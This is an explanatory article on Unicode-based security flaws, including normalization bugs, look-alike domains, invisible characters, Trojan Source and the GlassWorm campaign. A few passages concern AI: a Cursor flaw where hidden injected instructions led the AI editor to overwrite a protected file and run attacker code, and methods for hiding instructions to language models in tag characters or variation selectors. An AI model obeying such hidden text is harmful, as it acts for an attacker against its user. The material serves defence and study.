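The developers had assumed that a second application would change nothing, a property called idempotence: *f*(*f*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*). NFKC and case folding each have this property, but a combination of the two may not. If case folding runs first, it leaves a raised capital B unchanged because that character has no lowercase form. NFKC then turns it into an ordinary B, which becomes b only when the steps are run again. The Unicode Standard therefore repeats the steps in its definition of a match that ignores both case and compatibility differences, comparing NFKD(fold(NFKD(fold(NFD(*x*))))) for the two strings.

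Spotify's function came from Twisted, a Python networking library, which had taken the method from a specification for the chat protocol XMPP. The specification used a table of final results to avoid repeated steps, but the table covered only Unicode 3.2, and the raised capitals were added later. While Twisted ran on Python 2.4, such characters caused an error. Python 2.5 removed the error, so a routine upgrade introduced the vulnerability.

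As an emergency measure, Spotify accepted new names only if the function left them unchanged, which ruled out capital letters. It later replaced this with a test that runs the function twice and rejects the name if the results differ. Twisted fixed the underlying flaw in version 11.0.0. Spotify found a handful of hijacked accounts by searching for incorrect canonical names.

### GitHub: a reset link sent to the wrong address

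GitHub, the code-hosting service, converted the email address only once during a password reset, but then sent the reset link to the address as the person had typed it. Gracey's *Hacking GitHub's Auth with Unicode's Turkish Dotless 'I'* explains that when GitHub looked for a matching account, it treated a dotless ı as equal to an ordinary i. An attacker who owned mıke@example.org could therefore receive the reset link for mike@example.org.

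Lowercasing can't fully explain the GitHub flaw, although Gracey, who found it, says that GitHub lowercased the addresses. Standard lowercasing keeps ı and i distinct, and only uppercasing merges them, as Gracey's own table shows. The letters must have merged in some other step, perhaps when the database compared the addresses. In its statement, GitHub refers more generally to normalizing addresses to standard character sets.

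The attack required an email provider that allowed such letters before the @ sign. GitHub's mail server refused them in the domain, so a false gmail.com would not have worked. GitHub fixed the flaw by requiring the typed address to match the stored one. Eriksen's *Hacking Unicode Like a Boss* says the finders published the flaw on 28 November 2019, and CNCF's *GitHub delivered password resets to wrong addresses* notes that neither they nor GitHub mentioned any known attacks.

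Three weeks later, Django (2019) announced the same kind of flaw in its widely used Python web framework. Its developers introduced a stricter comparison based on Unicode's advice for identifiers and also sent the link to the stored address. The second change matters more because even a comparison that uses NFKC and case folding treats a Kelvin sign as a k. An attacker could still produce a match, but the link would go to the real owner. A loose comparison is safe for finding an account if the program then uses only the data stored with that account.

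### Host names that expand into a slash

Web addresses can contain letters from any script, but the system that looks up host names works in ASCII. Software therefore normalizes a host name and then encodes any remaining non-ASCII characters with Punycode, which produces names beginning with "xn--". Birch (2019) showed in *Host/Split*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, that normalization can add punctuation to the name. The sign ℀ (U+2100, "account of") normalizes to a/c, and a slash ends the host name in a web address.

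An attacker who owns example.ca can write the host name "example.c℀.office.com", which contains the character ℀ (U+2100). A program that checks the ending accepts it as a Microsoft address. Normalization turns ℀ into "a/c", so the address becomes "example.ca/c.office.com", and the browser connects to example.ca and treats the rest as a path.

Birch used this against OAuth, a system that lets people log in to one service through another. The login server sends a secret code to an approved web address, and older setups often approved any host ending in a given domain. When the server redirected Microsoft's Edge browser to the altered address to deliver the code, Edge went to the attacker's site instead. Newer setups usually require an exact host name. Birch tried to bypass this requirement with a page on office.live.com that forwarded visitors to Dropbox, but the attack failed because an unrelated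 bug garbled the special character.

He listed 15 characters that can split an address in this way, including ones that become a question mark, a number sign or an @. Python's address parser had the same weakness. The Python developer Dower (2019) explained in *urlsplit does not handle NFKC normalization* that the parser did not normalize addresses, so it could report a different host from the one a browser would contact.

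Microsoft fixed Edge, Internet Explorer and its .NET framework in February 2019. Python's developers released two patches, the second for a variant involving passwords in addresses, and Oracle fixed Java in July. Firefox and Chrome were already safe. But Microsoft didn't change the Windows function that converts host names, and the maintainers of the Linux library LibIDN told Birch that the library's behaviour was intended. Both the function and the library offer a strict mode that allows only letters, digits, hyphens and periods. Many developers don't use it because some old internal networks have underscores in their host names. They can instead isolate the host name, convert it and reject the result if it contains new punctuation, as Microsoft did in .NET.

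Birch also found a flaw in the opposite direction, when software decodes Punycode for display. An attacker could register a name whose encoded form contained a zero-width joiner. Gmail decoded the name and showed a sender address that looked exactly like someone else's, while its checks against forged email examined the attacker's encoded domain. If the recipient replied, Gmail dropped the joiner and sent the reply to the real person. Domain registrars block such names, but companies that hand out subdomains generally do not. Google had acknowledged the report but not fixed the problem when Birch gave the talk. Release 2.2.0 of the LibIDN2 library fixed that library's version of the flaw.

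### A cleaning step that came too late

The same ordering mistake reappeared in DNN, a program for managing websites. Searchlight Cyber's *Abusing Windows, .NET quirks, and Unicode Normalization to exploit DNN (DotNetNuke)* (2025) describes how DNN's upload page stripped folder names from a submitted file name, replaced extra dots and removed illegal characters before converting the name to ASCII. Fullwidth dots and backslashes passed every check and became ordinary ones during the conversion.

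The file name could then point to a computer on the internet. When DNN checked whether the file existed, Windows contacted that computer and could send it hashed login credentials, without the attacker having logged in. Despite the article's title, the conversion was a best-fit conversion through an old Windows code page rather than one of the four Unicode normalization forms, but this made no difference to the attacker.

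More than 50,000 websites are thought to use DNN, and Searchlight Cyber reports that the flaw affected versions from 6.0.0 until the developers patched it in 10.0.1. NVD's *CVE-2025-59547* records another flaw in how the same upload feature handled Unicode file names, which the developers did not fix until version 10.1.0.

### File names that are equal only to the file system

File systems have their own rules for comparing names. Apple's APFS, the standard file system on Macs, treats the NFC and NFD spellings of a name as the same. By default it also ignores case and matches ß with "ss". A program that compares these names byte by byte will treat them as different.

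Deno, which runs JavaScript programs outside a browser, lets users block a program from reading particular files. Until version 2.7.14, a program on a Mac could read a blocked file called "passwörter.txt" by spelling the ö as an o and a separate mark. The altered name didn't match the rule, so Deno allowed the request and the file system opened the blocked file. According to GitHub's *GHSA-8XPQ-CJCF-3WH9* (2026), different capitals or a ligature also worked, and the same flaw affected rules on writing files and running programs. Deno now converts both names to NFC and applies case folding before comparing them. Case folding splits the ligature into letters, which NFC alone would not do.

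The advisory recommended that users who could not upgrade list permitted files instead of forbidden ones. Deno then refuses an unexpected spelling because it matches nothing on the list. This advice depends on exact matching. The OAuth servers in Birch's attack also used a list of permitted addresses, but they checked only how the address ended.

OSV's *CVE-2026-23950* (2026) describes a related flaw in node-tar, a library that unpacks archives. To avoid conflicts, node-tar processes entries with the same path one after another. But it treated ß and "ss" as different, so it could process two entries at once that APFS, the Mac's file system, treated as one file. An attacker could exploit the timing, together with a link inside the archive, to overwrite files elsewhere on the computer. The fix in version 7.5.4 applies NFKD, then lowercasing, then uppercasing. This merges some names that APFS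 keeps separate, but the only effect here is that node-tar processes a few more entries in sequence.

Normalization that merges too many characters is dangerous when the result decides which data a visitor receives. Litestar, a Python framework for web services, used NFKD to turn web addresses into file names for stored responses. According to Aqua Security's *CVE-2026-25480* (2026), different addresses could get the same file name, so one page could return the contents of another. Litestar fixed this in version 2.20.0.

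A case mismatch can also help a prompt injection bypass file protections. The AI code editor Cursor used a case-sensitive check to protect sensitive configuration files. According to GCVE's *CVE-2025-59944* (2025), on a case-insensitive file system, instructions hidden in content could lead the AI to modify such a file under a differently capitalized name, and so run an attacker's code on the user's computer. Cursor fixed the flaw in version 1.7.

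### Longer text and new joins

Normalization can also make text much longer. The extreme case is U+FDFA, a single character for an Arabic phrase that honours the Prophet Muhammad. NFKC expands it to 18 code points, which takes it from 3 bytes to 33 in UTF-8. A form that accepts 100 characters and then normalizes them may have to store 1,800. This risk is much smaller with NFC, because the Unicode Consortium guarantees that it will at most triple the length of text in any encoding. Programs should limit length after normalization, and also before it so that an attacker can't submit an enormous input.

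Joining two normalized strings can produce an unnormalized one. If the first ends in a plain a and the second begins with a combining circumflex, each is valid NFC on its own, but NFC requires the joined pair to be the single character â. NFD has the same problem, since marks on either side of the join may need sorting. As with split surrogate pairs, a filter that handles a message in pieces can therefore miss a match. Normalizing again around the join solves this without reprocessing the whole text. Cutting a normalized string doesn't cause this problem, because any part of it is still normalized.

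This repair can take a lot of memory when the text contains long runs of marks. The Consortium's example is a digit 2 followed by 10,000 umlauts and a dot below. The dot belongs directly after the digit, so a program has to hold the whole sequence in memory before it can output the result. An optional format limits such runs to 30 marks by inserting an invisible character, U+034F, but the text is then not equivalent to the original.

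Normalization can also be slow enough to create a vulnerability. Python fixed the host-name flaw by adding an NFKC check to its URL parser, which Django used to process URLs that visitors typed into forms. On Windows, this check is extremely slow for certain characters, and Vulners' *CVE-2026-25673 Potential denial-of-service vulnerability in URLField via Unicode normalization on Windows* reports that an attacker could use this to overload a site. Django fixed the problem in versions 6.0.3, 5.2.12 and 4.2.29.

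## Look-alike characters

Normalization leaves a Cyrillic а in "pаypal" unchanged, so software needs data about appearance to catch the substitution. The Unicode Consortium publishes this data, with rules for using it, in the technical standard *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (current version edited by Hadley and Pournader, 2026). The standard is meant for identifiers, names that must refer to one particular thing, such as user names and web addresses.

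### Why different characters share a shape

Many look-alikes have a common ancestor. Latin and Cyrillic both descend from the Greek alphabet, and many capitals kept their form. In *248 cross-script confusable pairs that no standard covers*, the developer paultendo compared characters from different scripts in 230 macOS fonts and found 563 very similar pairs, 315 of them between Latin, Greek and Cyrillic.

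Other look-alikes are copies of the same letter. Unicode has separate bold, italic and sans-serif letters for mathematics, where the style of a letter can change its meaning. For example, U+1D5C2 is a sans-serif i, and NFKC turns it into an ordinary i. ASCII also contains look-alikes, such as the lowercase l, the capital I and the digit 1. In many fonts, r and n together resemble an m.

How alike two characters look depends on the font. In *Your font choice is a security decision*, paultendo lists 1,397 confusable pairs drawn from 230 fonts. An application that displays text only in Arial needs 239 of them, and one that uses only Trebuchet MS needs 47. Whisper Security's *Whisper visual-confusables* (2026) compares characters pixel by pixel in the three sets of fonts that browsers use for the address bar. It lists 2,402 pairs and grades how closely the two characters in each pair match.

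A short list is enough for a program that always displays names in its own font. An email provider needs the long list because it cannot know which font the recipient's software will use. Both sets of measurements score images by formula, but people differ in what they notice. As Hadley and Pournader point out, a reader who doesn't know a language may overlook an accent that a native speaker would spot at once.

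### The skeleton method

The Consortium's data file, confusables.txt, assigns each listed character a prototype, which is a character or short sequence that represents a group of look-alikes. The Cyrillic а maps to the Latin a, the digit 1 to the letter l, and œ to the sequence oe. A character not in the file is its own prototype.

Software uses these prototypes to compute a skeleton for each string. Two strings *X* and *Y* are confusable if skeleton(*X*) = skeleton(*Y*). The table shows the steps for "paypal" written with two Cyrillic letters.

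| Step | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Input | | p, U+0430, y, p, U+0430, l |
| Convert to NFD | gives both spellings of é the same code points | unchanged |
| Remove default-ignorable characters | removes zero-width spaces and the like | unchanged |
| Replace each character with its prototype | merges look-alikes | p, U+0061, y, p, U+0061, l |
| Convert to NFD again | tidies up any marks that the prototypes introduced | unchanged |

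The real "paypal" goes through all four steps unchanged, so the two skeletons are equal and the software reports the names as confusable. It would do the same for "paypa1" with the digit 1 at the end, or for "paypal" with a zero-width space in the middle.

The current version of the method adds a first step, in which the software puts the characters in display order and mirrors brackets and similar signs, because two strings can look the same in a left-to-right paragraph and different in a right-to-left one. The software can skip this step for a left-to-right comparison if the text has no Hebrew, Arabic or other right-to-left letters.

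The method sometimes matches strings that look different. Each character has a single prototype, so if A resembles B and B resembles C, then A and C also match. For instance, the dotless ı and the ordinary i look the same under an acute accent, so the file treats them as equal everywhere. Hadley and Pournader note that a measure of distance between characters would be more precise but would take much more computation and better data.

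### Why a skeleton cannot replace the text

A skeleton is useful only for comparison. It may mix several scripts or not be a valid name, and the skeleton of the number 11 is "ll". In *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, paultendo gives the example of the old long s, ſ. NFKC converts it to s, the letter it represents, while confusables.txt converts it to f, the letter it resembles, so a program that replaced text with its skeleton would turn "ſun" into "fun".

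A service may keep skeletons in an index to speed up comparisons, as long as it also keeps the original names. But the prototypes can change with each version of Unicode, so the service must recompute every stored skeleton when it upgrades. Two systems can exchange skeletons only if they use the same version. Before version 7.0, errors in the data meant that applying the method twice could give a different result from applying it once. The same kind of fault let attackers hijack Spotify accounts.

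*C++ Identifier Security using Unicode Standard Annex 39* describes a proposed warning for GCC, a widely used compiler, that uses skeletons as intended. The compiler computes a skeleton for each new name in a program and warns the developer if a different name already has the same skeleton, without changing either name. A website can likewise use skeletons to refuse a new user name that looks like an existing one, but it should not use them to decide whose account to open, since "mıke" and "mike" have the same skeleton.

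### How complete the tables are

The Consortium built the table partly by running programs over many fonts to find characters with identical glyphs. Volunteers, including native speakers of languages with different writing systems, contributed further lists. The editors then removed pairs that always looked different at ordinary sizes. They concentrated on characters that the standard recommends for identifiers, so the table covers other characters less thoroughly.

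Boucher tried a more automatic approach. He used VGG16, a neural network for image recognition, to turn each glyph in the free font Unifont into a list of numbers, then grouped similar glyphs with clustering algorithms. With careful tuning, the groups resembled those in the official tables. He gives no score for the agreement, so the result mainly suggests that clustering could help with rare fonts or newly added characters. For his own experiments, he used the official tables, which other researchers can reproduce.

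The official tables still have gaps. In *793 Unicode characters look like Latin letters but aren't (yet) in confusables.txt*, paultendo compared 426,509 pairs of characters and found 793 close matches missing from confusables.txt. This comparison predates version 18.0. According to the Unicode Consortium's *BETA Unicode® 18.0.0* (2026), the editors added part of a large backlog of public contributions for that version. They also removed many lines that the skeleton method never used, so a shorter file would not necessarily mean poorer coverage.

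The table can map one character to several, but it cannot record that two different sequences of characters look the same. In Tamil, for example, the word *shri* has two spellings that begin with different letters. Some widely used systems display them identically, but a skeleton check would treat them as different words.

### Detecting mixed scripts

Mixed-script detection checks whether all the characters in a string could belong to the same script. Unlike the skeleton method, it doesn't need a second string for comparison. Unicode lists the set of scripts *S*(*c*) in which each character *c* occurs, and the software computes the intersection *S*(*c*₁) ∩ *S*(*c*₂) ∩ … ∩ *S*(*c*ₙ). If the intersection is empty, the string is mixed.

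Digits, punctuation and mathematical letters count as belonging to every script. Japanese normally combines three scripts, so the standard adds combined writing systems such as "Japanese" to the sets, and ordinary Japanese text passes. Hadley and Pournader give several versions of the word "Circle":

| Version of "Circle" | Scripts in common | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| all Latin letters | Latin | single script |
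| Latin with three Cyrillic letters | none | mixed |
| all Cyrillic letters | Cyrillic | single script |
| Latin with the digit 1 for l | Latin | single script |
| all mathematical letters | every script | single script |

Only one of the four imitations fails the test. The standard therefore combines the test with a list of permitted characters, which excludes invisible characters and anything that NFKC would change, including the mathematical letters. It then defines six restriction levels that a service can choose from, each of which accepts everything the stricter levels accept.

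| Restriction level | What it allows |
|---|---|
| ASCII-Only | ASCII characters |
| Single Script | any one script |
| Highly Restrictive | Latin together with Chinese, Japanese or Korean writing |
| Moderately Restrictive | Latin together with one other widely used script, except Cyrillic or Greek |
| Minimally Restrictive | any mixture of scripts |
| Unrestricted | also characters outside the permitted list |

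"Paypal" with Cyrillic letters is only Minimally Restrictive, so a service that enforces any of the first four levels will reject it. Such a service will also reject harmless names such as Toys-Я-Us and Ωmega. Hadley and Pournader suggest that a registration service treat a flagged name as a "soft no", which the applicant can appeal.

A filter for ordinary prose has to be more lenient, because a Russian email may well contain an English product name. Boucher notes that multilingual people often mix languages within a sentence but rarely mix scripts within a word, so testing each word separately causes fewer false alarms. But the filter should not just delete the words that fail the test, since an attacker could then choose which words disappear.

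### A word wholly in another script

All the letters in "scope" have Cyrillic look-alikes. A version written entirely in Cyrillic uses a single script, so it gets the same restriction level as any Russian word. A skeleton comparison will detect it, but only if the software has been given "scope" as a name to protect.

Software could instead check whether a string has any look-alike in another script. Hadley and Pournader warn that this would flag many legitimate Latin and Cyrillic strings. They suggest considering the context. A Cyrillic look-alike of "circle" is reasonable under .рф, the Cyrillic domain for Russia, but suspicious under .com.

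### Punycode and the address bar

Look-alike characters are a potential problem for browsers in every domain name that contains non-ASCII letters. If both a's in "paypal.com" are Cyrillic, the name becomes xn--pypl-53dc.com in Punycode. "pypl" holds the ASCII letters in order, and "53dc" encodes the Cyrillic letters and their positions.

The decoder reads "53d" as the number 4,721. A new letter can go in any of five places before, between or after the four letters of "pypl", so the decoder divides by five and gets 944 with a remainder of 1. Adding 944 to 128, the first code point after ASCII, gives 1,072, which is the Cyrillic letter U+0430 in hexadecimal notation. The remainder places this letter after the first p. The final c stands for 2, so the decoder skips two letters, y and p, and inserts the same letter.

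A user who sees the Punycode is unlikely to mistake it for PayPal's address. But a browser that always displayed Punycode would make every Russian or Chinese domain name unreadable. Punycode itself can also mislead people. Boucher's example is xn--google.com, which encodes four Chinese characters that make no sense together.

Browsers therefore choose between the two forms. According to Mozilla's *IDN Display Algorithm*, until 2012 Firefox displayed Unicode only under a list of top-level domains whose registries had convinced Mozilla that they prevented spoofing. The list became hard to maintain as new top-level domains multiplied, and Mozilla added a test based on script mixing.

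Chrome also checks for script mixing. According to Chromium's *Internationalized Domain Names (IDN) in Google Chrome*, it applies the Highly Restrictive level with an extra limit on Latin letters. Chromium's developers moved up from the Moderately Restrictive level because .com, .net and .org already refused names that combined Latin with anything except Chinese, Japanese or Korean. That registry rule would also prevent anyone from registering xn--pypl-53dc.com.

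In an earlier revision of Chrome's rules, Chromium's developers had turned off the check for words wholly in another script because it would have blocked common names such as рф and the German word *bücher*. In 2017 the researcher Xudong Zheng exploited this gap by registering xn--80ak6aa92e.com, which spells "apple" entirely in Cyrillic. CIO reported that the address looked virtually identical to apple.com in Chrome, Firefox and Opera on Windows and Linux. On a Mac the l looked slightly different.

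Google fixed the problem in Chrome 58. The browser now displays Punycode if every letter in a name has a Latin look-alike and the name is under a top-level domain where Cyrillic is unusual. Mozilla declined to make a similar change. It said, in a reply quoted in Zheng's *Phishing with Unicode Domains*, that software could not detect such names and that domain owners should register the imitations themselves. Firefox users could protect themselves with a setting that always displays Punycode.

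Mozilla argued that only registries can guard against look-alike domain names without treating non-Latin scripts as second-class. Mozilla is right that a browser cannot compare a name with every other domain, whereas a registry knows all the names it has sold. A registry can also use a standard format to write rules that let the first name registered block its look-alikes. But Chrome's fix shows that a browser can detect many look-alikes without a complete list, at the risk of displaying some legitimate Cyrillic names under .com as Punycode.

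Chrome now also protects well-known sites individually. It removes accents from a domain name, computes the skeleton and displays Punycode if the result matches a top domain, as "googlé.com" would. If the skeleton matches one of the 500 top domains or a site the user has recently visited, Chrome may block the visit with a full-page warning. Imitations of less popular sites can still get through, especially if they use accented Latin letters, which pass every script test. In 2020, University of Illinois researchers reported examples on Mozilla's bug tracker, including imitations of .gov and .mil names that Chrome displayed in Unicode.

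The warning can also block legitimate sites. If a company owns both example.com and éxample.com, Chrome may stop visitors to the second address unless the company redirects them to the first. Password managers compare code points, so they will not fill in a PayPal password on a site whose name contains a Cyrillic letter, however convincing it looks.

### User names, packages and certificates

Punycode protects only domain names. In *"oy" is ѹ*, paultendo notes that look-alikes can also appear in user names, software package names, repository names and file paths, where software either doesn't check for them or checks only single characters. For example, someone could register "admin" with a Cyrillic а and pose as a site's administrator, or a developer could copy a familiar-looking name and install the wrong package. Boucher adds that look-alikes have caused vulnerabilities in the names on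 digital certificates, which are meant to prove who runs a site.

These services can check names more easily than a browser can, because each has a complete list of its own names. When someone requests a new user name or package name, the service can compute the name's skeleton and look for a match in the index. This catches names written wholly in Cyrillic as well as mixed ones, provided that the table contains the letters. However, a person with an honest Cyrillic name may have to choose another because someone has already registered a similar-looking Latin one.

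## Invisible characters and characters that change display order

Invisible characters have ordinary uses in many languages and in emoji, so software can't simply ban them. Attackers use some of them to hide text and others to change the order in which the characters in a line appear on screen.

### Joiners and zero-width spaces

In Persian, which uses the Arabic script, most letters join their neighbours. Writers usually put a zero-width non-joiner (U+200C) before the plural ending *-hâ*, as in *ketâb-hâ* ("books"), to keep it unjoined without adding a space. Otherwise, the *b* would join the ending and change shape. If writers used an ordinary space instead, software might treat the ending as a separate word or move it to the next line.

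In Devanagari, the script of Hindi, the letters for k and ṣ normally merge into one sign when no vowel comes between them. A zero-width non-joiner keeps them apart and leaves a small stroke under the k to mark the missing vowel. A zero-width joiner, U+200D, produces a shortened k beside a full ṣ. All three spellings stand for the same sounds, but a program that compares code points treats them as different words.

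The joiner also combines emoji, as in the family described earlier. It can turn a woman and a laptop into a single picture of a woman at a computer. Thai and Khmer writers don't put spaces between words, so they can use a zero-width space, U+200B, to mark where a line may break. Mathematical software has an invisible multiplication sign, U+2062, to show that *xy* means *x* times *y*, not a two-letter name.

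### Variation selectors and tag characters

Unicode has 256 variation selectors in two blocks. The first 16 run from U+FE00 to U+FE0F. A heart, U+2764, should appear as a red emoji when followed by U+FE0F and as a plain black symbol when followed by U+FE0E. The other 240, from U+E0100 to U+E01EF, specify the form of a Chinese character, which matters most for names. The names of the Japanese city of Katsuragi and the Tokyo ward of Katsushika both begin with 葛, but in different forms, and a selector after the character records which one the writer meant.

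Unicode added tag characters in 2001 to label the language of plain text, and later discouraged that use. Since 2017 they have spelled the region codes in the flag emoji for England, Scotland and Wales. The flag of England is a black flag (U+1F3F4) followed by the tag versions of the letters *gbeng* and a closing tag, for a total of seven code points and 28 bytes in UTF-8. Scotland's code is *gbsct* and that of Wales is *gbwls*. A phone whose font lacks these flags shows a plain black one.

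### How much text they can hide

Each tag character's code point is the matching ASCII character's code point plus E0000 in hexadecimal. A capital L is U+004C, so its tag version is U+E004C. Language Log's *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters* (2024) describes a file that appears to contain only a pair of square brackets but has 12 tag characters between them that spell "Language Log". Some readers saw a row of garbled letters instead, because their browsers had guessed the wrong encoding for the file.

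Tag characters can only copy ASCII, but the 256 variation selectors can hide any data because a byte has 256 possible values. The first selector can stand for the byte 0, the second for 1, and so on. Embrace The Red's *Sneaky Bits* credits this method to Paul Butler and adds another that needs only two different invisible characters, one for the binary digit 0 and one for 1. The letter A is 01000001 in binary, so encoding it this way takes a sequence of eight invisible characters.

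The costs differ a good deal. "Language Log" normally takes up 12 bytes, and the table shows what each method needs to hide it.

| Method | Invisible characters | UTF-8 bytes | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag characters | 12 | 48 | printable ASCII |
| Variation selectors | 12 | 48 | any data |
| Two characters as 0 and 1 | 96 | 288 | any data |

An alphabet of *k* invisible characters carries log₂ *k* bits per character, so two characters give 1 bit and 256 give 8. The two-character method is inefficient, as Embrace The Red acknowledges, but it can get a hidden message past a filter that blocks only tags and variation selectors. A program needs the encoding scheme to decode such a message, whereas many language models interpret tag characters directly, so tags are the usual choice for hiding instructions.

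### Invisible marks in training data

Authors can also use invisible characters to find out whether a company has trained a model on their work. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (Li, Eichler and colleagues, 2026) presents such a test for fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller, specialized collection of text.

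To find suitable characters, Li and colleagues tested the 235 code points that Unicode classes as control or format characters. They displayed each one in a terminal, a text document and a spreadsheet, and rejected any that were visible or disturbed the layout. Of the 130 that remained, they dropped nine that affect text direction and used the other 121 for their marks. The test did not cover variation selectors, which are also invisible, because Unicode classes them as combining marks. Li and colleagues note that some of the 130 may be visible in other programs.

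A mark consists of eight groups of four invisible characters. The first five groups are the cue and the last three are the reply. The author repeatedly inserts the groups between the words of a document, with most of the cue in one passage and the reply in the next. If a model trained on the document later receives a passage with the cue, it may continue with the reply.

The author also needs to rule out coincidence, so a trusted third party draws a set of marks at random, say 100, and the author publishes only one. During the audit, the author tries the cue for each of the 100 marks and ranks the marks by how often the model produces the matching reply. If the model never saw the documents, each mark is equally likely to rank first, so the published mark has at most a 1% chance of doing so. More generally, if there are *K* marks and the author accepts any rank up to *k*, the false positive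 rate is at most *k*/*K*.

The researchers fine-tuned two open models with about seven billion parameters, LLaMA-2 and Mistral, on blog posts, poems and news articles. In most cases, 40 of the 1,000 documents carried a mark. The audit detected 29 of the 30 marks, and the models never produced the reply linked to an unused mark in more than 100,000 attempts. With ten marked blog posts or poems, the models almost never produced the reply, but with 50 marked documents, a single prompt produced it between 43% and 90% of the time, depending on the model and the collection.

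The researchers also followed the 130 characters through the places where text usually travels before and after training.

| Where the text went | Characters that survived, out of 130 |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia, GitHub, Reddit and LinkedIn, copied from the page | 130 |
| Five of six public pipelines for cleaning training data | 130 |
| The pipeline of the Pile, an open training collection | 123 |
| DeepSeek's chatbot, asked to repeat the text | 130 |
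| ChatGPT, asked to repeat the text | 32 |
| PDF, read by a program | 20 |
| PDF, copied from Acrobat Reader | 6 |
| PDF, copied from Firefox | 0 |

These results are also relevant to attacks, because hidden instructions pass through the same channels. The web and the cleaning pipelines preserved almost all of the characters, but PDFs lost most of them. The number that survived in PDFs depended heavily on the font, with only two surviving in Helvetica.

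Anyone who suspects the marks can easily remove them by deleting the invisible characters. Paraphrasing the text with another model, or translating it into another language and back, also removed every mark. Typing errors and conversion to lowercase removed none, whereas lowercasing destroyed all the marks of an older method based on look-alike letters. Li and colleagues tested only a light form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters, and they do not claim that the method works for the much larger pretraining stage. A failed audit therefore proves little, but a successful one is strong evidence of copying unless someone has deliberately copied the mark into other text.

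### How the Bidirectional Algorithm orders text

Bidirectional controls don't store hidden text. They act through the Bidirectional Algorithm, which the Unicode Consortium defines in Annex #9 of the standard.

The algorithm first chooses a direction for the whole paragraph, normally that of the first letter with a clear direction. It then gives every character a level, with even levels running left to right and odd levels right to left. Latin letters in an English paragraph are at level 0 and Hebrew letters at level 1. Numbers run left to right even in Hebrew, so a number after a Hebrew word goes to level 2. Spaces and punctuation take their level from the text around them.

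Finally, the algorithm works down from the highest level to level 1, and at each level it reverses every unbroken run of characters at that level or above. In this example, capitals stand for Hebrew letters.

| Step | Line |
|---|---|
| Stored text | see ABC 12 |
| Levels | "see" and its space 0, "ABC" and its space 1, "12" 2 |
| Reverse level 2 | see ABC 21 |
| Reverse levels 1 and 2 | see 12 CBA |

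A Hebrew reader starts at the right end of the Hebrew passage and reads A, B, C and then the number 12. The algorithm reverses the digits twice, so they appear in their usual order.

Where the algorithm gets the order wrong, a writer can correct it with 12 bidirectional controls.

| Controls | Effect |
|---|---|
| Marks: U+200E, U+200F, U+061C | act like an invisible letter with a direction |
| Embeddings: U+202A, U+202B | begin a passage with its own direction |
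| Overrides: U+202D, U+202E | begin such a passage and force every character in it to follow that direction |
| Isolates: U+2066 to U+2068 | begin a passage that does not affect the order of the text around it |
| Closing characters: U+202C, U+2069 | end these passages |

In Boucher's account-number example, the stored digits 4321 appear as 1234 because a right-to-left override before them makes the algorithm treat them like Hebrew letters. They go to level 1 instead of level 2, so the algorithm reverses them only once. With a right-to-left embedding, the digits would have kept their ordinary behaviour and gone to level 2, where the algorithm would have reversed them twice and they would still have appeared as 4321.

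Overrides reverse the letters in words, which is a drawback for an attacker, but isolates can move whole words and leave them readable. Unicode added isolates in 2013, mainly so that a web page could insert a name in an unknown script without disrupting the order of the text around it. Suppose a right-to-left isolate contains two left-to-right isolates, the first holding "abc" and the second "def". The outer isolate runs from right to left, so "abc" appears on the right and "def" to its left. The reader sees "defabc", although the file stores "abc" first. By nesting isolates in this way, a writer can display the pieces of a line in almost any order.

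### Trojan Source

Program code is a good target for this because people review it on a screen, while a compiler translates the stored characters. In 2021 Boucher and Ross Anderson published Trojan Source (CVE-2021-42574), an attack in which the reviewer and the compiler read the same line differently.

Most programming languages don't allow bidirectional controls in commands or names, but do allow them in comments, which are notes for human readers that the compiler skips, and in strings, which are text that the program handles as data. An attacker can put controls there and still have valid code. On screen, the controls then make part of the comment or string appear where a command would normally be, or make a command look like part of a comment.

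Boucher describes three variants. In an early return, the word "return" appears to end a harmless description at the start of a function, but in the stored text it comes after the description and is a command that stops the function. A function that should subtract money from an account would then do nothing. In commenting-out, a reviewer sees a security check that appears to be active code, but the compiler skips it because it is part of a comment. In a stretched string, some of what looks like a comment is part of the string before it. A program that appears to compare a user's role with the word "user" would really compare it with a longer text, and the comparison would fail.

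The attack worked in C, C++, C#, JavaScript, Java, Rust, Go, Python, SQL, Bash, Assembly and Solidity. The controls lose their effect at the end of a line, so each deception has to fit on one line, but that can be enough to disable a check. An outsider could propose such a change to an open-source project, and every program that later included the project's code would inherit the flaw. Editors that colour comments and commands differently usually work from the stored order, so a word inside an apparent comment may have the wrong colour, which is a clue that reviewers reading plain text don't have.

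Boucher and Anderson gave software makers 99 days to prepare before publishing. The disclosure led to patches for dozens of compilers, editors and code-hosting sites. GitHub began showing a warning above files that contain bidirectional controls, and Microsoft's editor VS Code began highlighting the characters. The Rust project released version 1.56.1 on the day of publication, and its compiler now rejects the controls in comments and strings unless the programmer explicitly permits them. The GCC compiler has warned about unclosed controls in comments and strings since version 12.

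Go's developers did not change their compiler, arguing that editors and review tools should handle the control characters. This approach has some merit because reviewers decide whether to accept code before anyone compiles it, and one change to a code-hosting site covers every language. But a compiler check works no matter which program the reviewer used, and it affects little existing code. Rust's security team searched every package in the language's public registry and found the control characters in the code of only five, none of them malicious.

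The Unicode Consortium also disputed that its algorithm was at fault and described the problem as a consequence of how international text works. The algorithm displays Hebrew text as it should, and changing it to protect code would make that text harder to read. The warnings therefore only tell a reviewer that the order on screen may differ from the order in the file, without removing the ambiguity.

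A warning also comes too late for programs already built from poisoned code. Boucher therefore proposed that compilers store in each program a compressed record of its source files' fingerprints, which takes about 2.1 bytes per file. If someone later found a Trojan Source attack in a file, users could search their programs for that file's fingerprint.

### GlassWorm

The warnings that followed Trojan Source focused on characters that change the display order of text. According to Endor Labs, a security company, variation selectors received much less attention, and criminals used them to hide malicious code from reviewers in a campaign called GlassWorm.

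The malicious code is stored in a string that looks empty, with each byte encoded as one variation selector. A few lines of visible code convert the selectors back into bytes and run the result. SecurityWeek reports that Koi, the security firm that named the campaign, compared the string's appearance to blank lines or whitespace. OpenSourceMalware's *GlassWorm Invades GitHub, NPM, VS Code, and Python* (2026) examined one string that held about 8 kilobytes of code. Because most selectors take up four bytes, such a string adds around 32 kilobytes of invisible text to a file.

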